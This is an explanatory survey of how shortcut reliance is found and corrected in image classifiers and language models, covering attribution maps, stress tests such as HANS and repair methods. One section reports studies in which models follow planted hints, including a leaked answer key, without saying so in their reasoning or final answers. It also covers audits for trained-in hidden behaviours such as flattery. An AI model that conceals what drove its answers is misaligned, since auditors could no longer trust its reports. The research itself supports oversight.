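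More recently, Garg and colleagues used attribution maps to interpret the groups their tree had found. In one dataset of skin photographs, coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Among the benign lesions, the tree sent 99.7% of those with a patch to the easy branch and 47.3% of those without one to the hard branch. Grad-CAM maps of a few random examples from each branch highlighted the patch in the easy branch and the lesion in the hard one. A viewer who knew nothing about the patches could plausibly have identified them from this contrast.

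But the patches seem to have hurt performance very little. On images without patches, a standard model had an AUC of 0.922 and the tree had 0.924. So a clean split between two groups, even with maps that highlight an obvious cue, is weak evidence that the cue is causing many errors.

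## Do the same trade-offs hold for text and language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. Attribution can also miss cues that text models are known to use, and its results depend heavily on the attribution formula. Language models can also write out their reasoning, which gives auditors another kind of explanation to compare with how the output changes when someone edits the prompt.

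### Attribution on words

A text model splits its input into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, often several hundred. The gradient for a token is a list of the same size, so the auditor has to reduce it to one score. The score can be the gradient's length as a vector, its plain mean, or the sum of its products with the embedding. The choice affects the result. For example, a gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.2 but a mean of 0.

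Integrated gradients also needs a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black image. Practitioners use an all-zero embedding or the embedding of a placeholder such as the mask token. LIME avoids gradients by hiding random sets of words many times and fitting a linear model to the changes in the output.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared these methods on short film-review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. They enlarged each training set by 20% with texts in which made-up tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, one token was enough to determine it. In another, a second token also had to be present, and in a third, the label depended on the order of two tokens.

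They then checked that the models used the shortcut. Models trained on the enlarged sets scored at least 99.7% on new texts labelled by the planted rule, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Finally, they measured precision, the share of the top-ranked tokens that were planted ones (the top token for the simplest shortcut, the top two for the others). Averaging their results over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut gives:

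| Method | LSTM, mean (range) | BERT, mean (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.61 (0.37–1.00) | 0.98 (0.87–1.00) |
| Gradient, plain mean | 0.35 (0.20–0.60) | 0.42 (0.38–0.45) |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.82 (0.35–1.00) | 0.44 (0.29–0.59) |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 0.84 (0.71–1.00) | 0.65 (0.47–0.99) |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.85 (0.66–1.00) | 0.83 (0.59–1.00) |

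The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM, an older design that reads text in sequence. A method that did well on an easy shortcut could still do poorly on a harder one. On full film reviews, gradient times embedding had a precision of 1.00 for the LSTM with a single planted token, but 0.35 when the shortcut required a second token. Bastings and colleagues think a poor choice of formula also explains why another group, which used the plain mean, had found single planted tokens only 12% to 13% of the time.

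Each result comes from one training run, so small differences mean little. An auditor with a new kind of model would have to plant a shortcut in a copy of it to learn which formula to trust. The experiment also favoured attribution in some ways, because every test text contained the cue and the experiment did not measure false alarms in models that ignored it. With the ordered pair, even a perfect map would highlight two tokens without showing that their order mattered.

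In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used a more natural cue, actors' names. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, with one actor's name only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. Although the names were in only 0.3% of the training reviews, swapping them into reviews of the opposite sentiment lowered accuracy from 77% to 44%. When the names were in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a swapped name.

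They then tested whether attribution scores could distinguish the shortcut name from a random name in the same place, which is a fairer test than checking whether the name is highlighted at all. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients. A new method traces the decision through the model's attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). It did about as well as LIME or better, and needed one run of the model instead of 3,000. But the researchers designed it after studying how GPT-2 processed these same planted names, and they say it needs testing on other kinds of shortcut.

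There is little evidence on newer models. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared integrated-gradients scores with the effect of removing tokens in two recent open models. The correlation was weaker when the comparison included every token, perhaps because most tokens had low scores that were mostly noise. That detailed check covered only ten examples per model.

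### Word overlap in language inference

Some shortcuts in text depend on how two sentences relate rather than on any particular word. In natural language inference, a model can do well by answering "yes, it follows" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on the MNLI dataset did this. MNLI contained 2,158 examples that supported the overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it.

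They built a stress test called HANS around three versions of the rule:

- *Lexical overlap*: the second sentence uses only words from the first. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first. "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced".
- *Constituent*: the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept".

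For each version, they wrote five sentence templates in which the rule gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 30,000 in total. A model that follows the rule should score 100% on one half and 0% on the other, and the four models they tested came close:

| Model | MNLI test set | HANS, rule is right | Lexical overlap, rule is wrong | Subsequence, rule is wrong | Constituent, rule is wrong |
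|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA (ignores word order) | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM (reads in sequence) | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN (uses grammar trees) | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

The sentences are somewhat hard for people too. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%), so their errors didn't follow the overlap rule.

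An attribution map would probably not have revealed this. A competent model also has to attend to "doctor", "paid" and "actor" to judge whether the doctor paid the actor, so a map that highlights those words looks reasonable. Bastings and colleagues left overlap out of their experiment partly because word scores are poorly suited to it. But HANS could expose the rule only because someone had already suspected it.

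The original HANS results describe the leading models of their day, but small models still fail the test. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), baseline models fine-tuned for inference answered "yes" to 94.7% of HANS examples, which limits their accuracy to about 55%. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report 52.4% accuracy for BERT and 74.5% for RoBERTa, a BERT model with more pretraining.

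HANS scores for 2026 frontier models are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from a different test. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) deleted all the nouns from natural language inference examples and measured how much of a model's above-chance performance remained. On MNLI, GPT-4o kept 56% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%. Both models must be using something other than the nouns, which could be valid evidence in the remaining words, a shortcut, or memory of the published benchmark.

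Ravuru and Srivastava also automated the search for possible shortcuts. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that checks whether a text has the pattern. The researchers use statistical tests to keep only the patterns that predict a label. A second language model then rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the right answer, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

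On MNLI, this produced ten patterns, including three forms of word overlap. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, although it multiplied the odds of its label by ten in the data.

The method works without attribution and doesn't need a human to name the cue. However, MNLI's biases are well known, and the language model that proposed the patterns was probably trained on papers about them, so finding them again is weak evidence that the method could find unknown ones. The method also can't find cues that are hard to express as a simple program, such as writing style.

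### Hints that models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step account of their reasoning, before they answer. An auditor can read it, much like an attribution map, to see what the model relied on. To test how often the account reveals this, researchers plant a hint in the prompt and compare the answers with and without it. If the answer changes to the hinted one, the model probably followed the hint, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions using it.

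*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who found in 2023 that suggested answers and similar biases changed models' outputs without appearing in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint in 2025. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

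Young extended the test to twelve open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions, using five kinds of written hint that each pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs, roughly a third of the total. Young then measured acknowledgement of the hints in two ways. The first used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 as a strict judge of whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second, more lenient procedure counted any matching phrase, such as "the professor said", as acknowledgement and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three other models.

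| Hint | Cases where the answer followed it | Acknowledged, strict judge | Acknowledged, lenient procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
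| All | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

So an auditor reading the reasoning would have missed 30% of these cases by the strict standard and 17% by the lenient one. For the professor's opinion, the figures are 46% and 3%. The lenient standard may be closer to what an auditor needs at first, because even a passing mention of the professor can prompt them to test that cue. The strict standard better reflects whether the reasoning discloses that the model relied on the cue.

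The acknowledgment rate also depends on the model. Under the strict judge, it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging criteria and perhaps the model version differed too, so neither number is a fixed property of the model. Young compared only one answer with the hint and one without. Some answers might have changed after any added sentence, so a neutral sentence of similar length would have been a useful control.

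Users often see only the final answer, which is much less informative than the reasoning trace. In a rougher count based on keywords, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested final answers in eleven frontier models and also measured false alarms. They asked each question once with a user's suggestion and four times without it. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it and at most once without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or didn't give that answer with it. They left out the remaining cases. They told every model to end its response by naming any information its answer depended on.

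Nine of the eleven models named only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini named 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference, so its statements were little better than guesses. GPT-5.5 had the best balance, but it still named only 55% of the influential suggestions and wrongly credited 23% of the others.

Training can improve these reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four small open models on their own answers, after correcting the final statement to match the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on influential and non-influential suggestions, rose to between 0.85 and 0.90, where 0.50 is chance. Training one of the models to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning instead gave a balanced accuracy of 0.74 for the reasoning but left it at 0.50 for the final answer. The improved reports still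 depended on edits, because the removal test supplied the training labels.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an account can be incomplete without being false. A short narrative can't include everything that affected an answer, and in some of their settings more computation raised the share of hints mentioned to as much as 90%. This is a good reason not to call every omission deceptive. But an auditor will still miss a shortcut that the reasoning omits, so auditors should read more than one sample of it.

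Real biases may be less conspicuous than planted hints. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) searched for unplanted biases in seven language models that made hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Their software proposed biases, tested whether each one changed the decisions, and kept those that did but that the models' reasoning did not cite as a justification. It found effects of gender, race and religion that earlier researchers had identified by hand, and effects of Spanish fluency and formal writing that had not been known in these models. Behavioural tests can therefore uncover a cue that no person has named, as long as the software proposes it.

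### Internal features and behavioural tests

Newer tools inspect a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing a text. For example, a *sparse autoencoder* breaks the activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once, and labels each feature in words. Other tools use a language model to describe the activations or answer questions about them.

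In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether three such tools help predict what an edit will do. They first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and investigate it by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. Gemma had relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. A complete investigation cost about $1 to $2.

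The researchers then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Access to the internal tools did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two open models. The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output explicitly identified the feature as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that worked.

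This is the closest language-model counterpart to the image experiments in which maps highlighted a watermark whether or not the network relied on it. It doesn't show that internal inspection is useless, because Karvonen and colleagues studied only behaviours that a prompt edit could explain, which favours edits, and did not allow the tools to change activations. Not all of the behaviours were shortcuts.

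Internal tools have done better when researchers deliberately trained a behaviour into a model, but *AuditBench* (2026) found them less effective than the best tools that only send prompts and read the replies. In its tests, an AI agent used different tools to identify hidden behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion. The five internal tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained in one way, but left it at roughly 34% for models trained in another.

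Internal features may be more useful for screening datasets. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that these features recovered correlations planted in a collection of texts, while a language model that read the same texts found the correlations inconsistently. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a real example from a dataset of human and AI-written text. A feature that responded to punctuation separated the two classes well, which led the researchers to notice that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. But they could have found the same cue by checking which tokens a simple logistic regression classifier responded to most strongly.

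## Which methods win when all are run on the same models?

Most studies test a method on their own models and data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Delzer and Bender ran five methods for correcting shortcuts on the same nine image classifiers. Four of the methods need labels for which images carry the cue. The researchers ran those four twice, once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. The study therefore tests both how well each method repairs a model and how well attribution maps identify the images that carry the cue.

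### The nine models

| Dataset | Task | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | Opacity of a watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain breast cancer? | Colour cast of each hospital's slides |
| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle dormant or growing? | Size of the follicle |

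Delzer and Bender built two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. The symmetric version has the same 49/1/1/49 split as the bird example. In the asymmetric version, the groups make up 25%, 25%, 49% and 1%, so the cue is evenly split in one class and there is only one minority group. Every minority group has eight training images and two validation images. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 images with a natural correlation, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

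The researchers trained one ResNet-18, a standard small network, from scratch on each version. They kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, as a developer unaware of the shortcut would. They then tried to correct that same network with each method.

### Five ways to correct a model

*Group DRO*, which Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

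J(θ) = max over groups g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and shifts weight towards those whose loss has been high. It also adds C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant, because low training loss on a small group doesn't reliably mean low loss on new data. The added term is seven times as large for a minority group of 8 images as for a majority group of 392.

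*Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, on a set with the same number of images from each group. It assumes that the network has already learned the valid features but gives them too little weight. Here the set had 32 images, eight per group, except for Follicles, where it had 372.

P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both start by finding the direction that corresponds to the cue in a hidden layer. Let a be the list of activations for an image, and let q be 1 if the image has the cue and 0 if it doesn't. One way to estimate the direction is

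v = cov(a, q) / var(q)

Since q is either 0 or 1, this equals the mean activation of images with the cue minus the mean activation of images without it. The calculation uses images from a single class so that v reflects the cue and not the class.

P-ClArC scales v to length 1 and adds a step to the network that moves every image to the same position along v:

a′ = a − v (v · (a − z))

Here z is the mean activation of images without the cue. Suppose a has one entry for the shape of the cells and one for the colour of the slide, with a = (3, 5) and z = (2, 1). If v = (0, 1), then a′ = (3, 1), which returns the colour to its mean without the cue and leaves the shape unchanged. But if v wrongly points partly along the shape, say (0.6, 0.8), then a′ = (0.72, 1.96), which also removes most of the shape signal. In most versions, Delzer and Bender had only eight minority images to estimate v from.

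RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ (∇ₐf(a) · v)²

The function f is a weighted sum of the class scores. The term in brackets measures how fast f changes as the activations move in the direction of the cue, so the penalty is zero for a model that does not use the cue.

*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) needs no group labels. It uses generated counterfactuals, images that software alters until the model changes its answer:

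1. Train a diffusion model on the same biased images.
2. For each training and validation image, generate four altered versions that flip the model's answer.
3. Ask a teacher, ideally a human expert, whether each version really belongs to the new class.
4. If it doesn't, add it to the training data with its original label.
5. Retrain the last layer on the enlarged dataset.

The added images supply combinations that the training data lacked, such as an unsmiling face with a bold watermark. Because CFKD creates these examples itself, it is the only one of the five methods that can work when the minority groups are empty.

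### How well they repaired the models

These are the average group accuracies on test images when every method except CFKD had the true group labels. The methods run from the highest mean to the lowest:

| Dataset version | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
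| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
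| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD had the best average group accuracy on six of the nine versions. Its lead on worst-group accuracy was much smaller, and it came first on only four. It failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where average group accuracy did not change and worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers examined the generated tissue images but could not find out why.

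Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explainable AI, among which they count P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, generally beat the other two. The ClArC methods use directions in a hidden layer, CFKD uses edited images, and the group labels behind these results came with the datasets, so the results are not evidence for attribution maps.

Some of the differences are also too small to trust. On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with the SpRAy labels and 79.6% with the true labels, even though the SpRAy labels were wrong for only about 3 of 1,000 images. If such a small change in the labels can come with a seven-point difference, only three of CFKD's six wins (symmetric Squares, symmetric Smiling and asymmetric Blond) are clearly larger than the noise. On Follicles, which has about 150 test images, CFKD's 1.2-point lead over DFR could come from one or two images.

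Much of this noise comes from the choice of settings. The researchers chose the settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC by average group accuracy on the validation images, where each of the four minority images changes the result by 12.5 points. A model that is right about minority images half the time has a one in sixteen chance of classifying all four correctly, so a search over many settings will find some that do so by luck. On asymmetric Blond, inserting P-ClArC's extra step after layer 1 scored best on the validation images, but inserting it after layer 6 gave the best test result. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a layer. It writes the image itself as a sum of predefined patterns, attributes the prediction to each pattern, and removes the ones responsible for the shortcut.

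CFKD did not have this problem, because its settings were chosen using the share of altered images that its teacher accepted as genuine members of the new class. But the teacher in these experiments was a second network, trained on balanced data, which stood in for an expert. A developer with enough balanced data to train that network could use it instead of the biased one. A human could probably replace the teacher network for smiles and hair colour. This is less certain for tissue samples, since Delzer and Bender say it takes expert knowledge to judge whether the generated images are realistic.

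Bender also developed CFKD and extended it in a 2025 paper with Delzer and other colleagues, so a comparison by another team would be useful.

The two simpler methods, DFR and Group DRO, were at a disadvantage. DFR's developers recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but here it had to reuse training images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to reduce. On Follicles, where the network's initial accuracy on the retraining set was only 81.6%, DFR came second. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it started from a network that had usually memorised its minority images.

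### How well SpRAy found the groups

SpRAy produced usable group labels for five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. (The text of the study names symmetric Smiling as the version left out, but its tables report results for that version and none for the asymmetric one.)

The labels were nearly perfect for Squares, where the cue is simple and fills most of the image. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy assigned 30 unsmiling faces to the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. The copyright tag in the horse pictures was easier to cluster, perhaps because it was either present or absent, while this watermark varied only in opacity.

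Even these results took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the groups differed so much in size, so Delzer and Bender plotted the attribution maps as points on a plane and drew the clusters by hand. They also had to try different network layers, and found that clear-looking maps did not reliably lead to good clusters. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone without that knowledge would have found the same clusters.

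On symmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped some images by a black bar that covered part of the slide. The bar happened to appear only on healthy tissue in this sample. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count both results as failures because they needed labels for the intended cue. An auditor who didn't know the cue might be glad to learn about the black bar. But the watermark experiments of Clark and colleagues showed that a conspicuous object can attract attribution in a model that doesn't use it, and nobody tested whether the model relied on the bar. Pasting it onto images of cancerous tissue would have settled the question.

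For the five versions with usable labels, replacing the true labels with SpRAy's reduced the average improvement from 13.9 to 10.7 points for P-ClArC and from 15.4 to 12.1 points for RR-ClArC. On Follicles, RR-ClArC with SpRAy labels scored 68.8%, below the 72.5% with no correction.

### What the errors alone would have shown

Delzer and Bender did not run Just Train Twice or any other method that infers groups from errors, but their accuracy figures are enough to work out what an auditor would have seen by looking at the misclassified images.

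The uncorrected model for symmetric Squares made five errors on its 200 validation images. Its average group accuracy of 49.7% means that the four group accuracies add up to about 1.99. The majority groups have 98 images each and the minority groups 2, so if the model got all four minority images and one majority image wrong, the sum is

0 + 0 + 1 + 97/98 = 1.99

No other split of the five errors gives this result. Three minority errors and two majority errors, for example, would give a sum of 2.48.

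Four of the five misclassified images had a background that broke the usual pattern. An auditor who placed them next to correctly classified images of the same class would probably have noticed the background without an attribution map. The auditor would have needed the validation images, because the model made no errors on its training data.

The same calculation works for the other planted versions. The next table compares the number of errors with the number of images that SpRAy assigned to the minority groups, both counted over all 1,000 images.

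| Dataset version | Misclassified images | Minority images among them | Images SpRAy assigned to minority groups | Minority images among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 5 | 4 of 20 | 21 | 19 of 20 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 16 | 2 of 10 | 9 | 9 of 10 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 94 | 17 of 20 | 42 | 13 of 20 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 45 | 2 of 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Blond, symmetric | 16 | 2 of 20 | No usable labels | – |
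| Blond, asymmetric | 22 | 1 of 10 | No usable labels | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 2 | 2 of 20 | 11, cancer images only | 8 of 10 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 23 | 1 of 10 | 11 | 9 of 10 |

Where SpRAy worked, it usually found far more of the minority images than a list of the model's errors did, because it can group images that the model classified correctly, including those it had memorised. Symmetric Smiling is the exception because that model also made 82 errors on its training images, 13 of them on minority images.

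This is a real advantage of attribution maps for a developer who needs group labels, but the comparison favours them less for an auditor who only wants to know whether something is wrong. People who knew the cue drew SpRAy's clusters by hand, while anyone with class labels can list the errors. Most or all of the errors on symmetric Squares and symmetric Camelyon17 came from minority groups, although the Camelyon17 result rests on only two tissue images. Neither approach would have helped an auditor much on either version of CelebA Blond.

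The error lists are short mainly because the models had memorised their training images and only 200 images were held out. An auditor could get longer lists with cross-validation, splitting the data into five parts and training five models, each on four of the parts, so that every image is held out once. On symmetric Squares, the model's accuracy on new images was 1.8% for its worst group and about as low for the other minority group, so with cross-validation nearly all twenty minority images should appear among the errors. Garg and colleagues describe a related method, XRM, which trains two networks on separate halves of the data and collects each network's confident mistakes on the other half. Testing XRM against SpRAy on these nine versions would fill the largest gap in the study.

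### Clustering maps or clustering features

*ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) tested whether clustering attribution maps has any advantage over clustering a network's internal features directly. It computed an LRP map for every validation image, clustered the maps, and combined each image's cluster with its class label to form an inferred group. It then retrained the last layer on those groups with DFR. For comparison, it combined DFR in the same way with GEORGE, an earlier method that clusters the features of the network's second-to-last layer.

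The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA (blond hair and gender), handwritten digits whose colour matched the class 99% of the time, and UrbanCars. In UrbanCars, the model has to tell city cars from country cars, and each usually appears with a matching background and a matching second object. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Groups used for retraining | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits | UrbanCars, background | UrbanCars, object |
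|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 76.8% | 41.1% | 39.6% | 55.6% | 50.8% |
| Clusters of features | 91.7% | 83.3% | 71.7% | 69.1% | 76.9% |
| Clusters of attribution maps | 92.5% | 84.4% | 72.5% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| True groups | 92.1% | 86.9% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 84.7% |

Clustering the maps did better than clustering the features on all five, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Each figure is an average of five runs, and the scores varied little between runs, so the advantage is probably real. But it is small, since clustering the features achieved 85% to 98% of the improvement that clustering the maps did.

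Some of the improvement may not depend on the inferred groups. In the Waterbirds validation set, each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, so retraining the last layer on any random sample from each class would weaken the link between background and label. Chakraborty and colleagues report no control with meaningless groups, which would have measured this effect. The CelebA result is more informative, since only 182 of CelebA's 19,867 validation images show blond men. Even so, 182 is far more than the two images per minority group that Delzer and Bender had, which may partly explain why clustering maps looks much more dependable here.

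The maps helped most when UrbanCars contained both shortcuts at once. The next table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when one or both cues are unusual for the type of car:

| Groups used for retraining | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 8.2 | 14.2 | 69.0 |
| Clusters of features | 7.0 | 15.4 | 63.4 |
| Clusters of attribution maps | 5.9 | 9.9 | 30.7 |
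| True groups, background only | 0.3 | 29.2 | 33.2 |
| True groups, object only | 16.3 | 0.5 | 19.1 |
| True groups, both cues | 4.6 | 5.4 | 14.2 |

When both cues were unusual, clustering the features hardly helped, while clustering the maps more than halved the loss. This is the study's best evidence that attribution contains information that is harder to extract from the features, although it comes from one artificial dataset. The table also shows that retraining with the true background labels almost removed the model's dependence on the background but doubled the loss from an unusual object, which is a risk for a developer who knows about only one shortcut.

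The groups ExMap finds by clustering attribution maps can also replace the group labels that Just Train Twice needs for tuning. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% with ExMap's groups, 86.7% with true group labels for the validation set, and 62.5% with no group information.

Neither attribution maps nor model errors are clearly the better source of inferred groups. ExMap did better than the error-based tree of Garg and colleagues on Waterbirds but worse on CelebA, and the two teams trained their networks differently. A developer can also use ExMap to repair a model without learning what the shortcut was.

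### Comparisons that begin with a known cue

Other recent comparisons start from a cue that someone has already identified. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) compares training methods that penalise a model for giving weight to regions that a person has marked as irrelevant. Its own method, Cert-R⁴, had the best score on all but one measure across four of the six datasets. The results show that attribution can guide a repair, but a person must first mark the cue, such as the hospital tag.

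In 2026, Achara and colleagues used attribution to identify images that a model was likely to misclassify. They extended OSCAR to produce maps for single images. OSCAR compares the audited model with one trained on balanced data and one that predicts the cue. They sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns, calculated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images, and then ranked the other half by risk. Across five datasets and two network designs, the riskiest 20% of images contained 32% to 74% of the errors.

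Random selection would find 20% of the errors, but someone who already has labels for the cue could do better by choosing images only from the minority groups. The test sets were balanced, so these groups made up half of the images. If all the errors were in those groups, choosing from them at random would find 40%. Seven of the ten combinations of dataset and network did clearly better than 40%, two were about equal and one was worse.

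The maps were less successful at showing which pixels caused the errors. When Achara and colleagues covered the regions that the maps associated with the shortcut, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank for some models and grew for others. It grew on Waterbirds, where the shortcut is known to be the background. This does not prove that the maps were wrong, because covering part of an image can disrupt a model's predictions for other reasons. But a developer could not have used the result to confirm that the model relied on the regions the maps marked.

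## What does each route cost, and in what order should an auditor use them?

The comparisons so far rank methods by accuracy, as if the auditor already had the labels, the second dataset and the expert that each method needs. In practice, these make up most of the bill. The routes also differ in whether someone has to name the cue before the work can start:

| Route | Data | Labels | Computing | Expert time | Knowledge needed beforehand |
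|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading attribution maps | Images that contain the cue | None | One backward pass for a gradient map, about 3,000 model runs for LIME | About 300 maps to meet a cue present in 1% of images | What counts as valid evidence |
| Screening a whole dataset with maps or components | Most of the training set | Class | One map or score per image | 13 hours for 1,000 ImageNet classes | None in theory, often the cue in practice |
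| External test | Images from a second source | Class | One run per image | Labelling every image | Nothing about the cue |
| Counterfactual edit | Existing images | None for a flip rate | Three runs per image (original, edit, control) | Little for a pasted tag, one to three minutes for most hand-written text edits | The cue |
| Generated counterfactuals | Enough images to train a generator | None | The heaviest in Delzer and Bender | Judging up to four altered versions per image | What counts as valid evidence |
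| Just Train Twice | The training set | Class, plus the cue for 119 validation images (Waterbirds) or 993 (CelebA) | Two training runs per setting | Labelling the cue | The cue |
| Worst-group accuracy | About 100 images per group | Class and cue | One run per image | Finding and labelling rare groups | The cue |

Tuning Just Train Twice takes computing time as well as labels. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy was high when the first model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for fewer or more, so a developer has to try several stopping points.

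External tests are the hardest to price. Delzer and Bender describe medical data as scarce and costly to obtain, but published prices for a second hospital's images are hard to find. The number of images needed is easier to estimate. At the 1.0% pneumonia rate in the Indiana data, a random sample would need about 10,000 X-rays to include 100 with pneumonia. A hospital can search its records for the diagnosis instead, but someone still has to approve the release, remove patients' names and check the labels.

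Auditing with attribution maps mainly takes expert time. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a model for editing chest X-rays, points out that experts have to review large sets of maps by hand to find shortcuts. Clustering should reduce that work, but it created more for Delzer and Bender, who had to compare plots for different network layers and numbers of eigenvectors. An intermediate layer worked best for the squares, while layers near the end usually worked best for the other datasets.

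### The cost of repair

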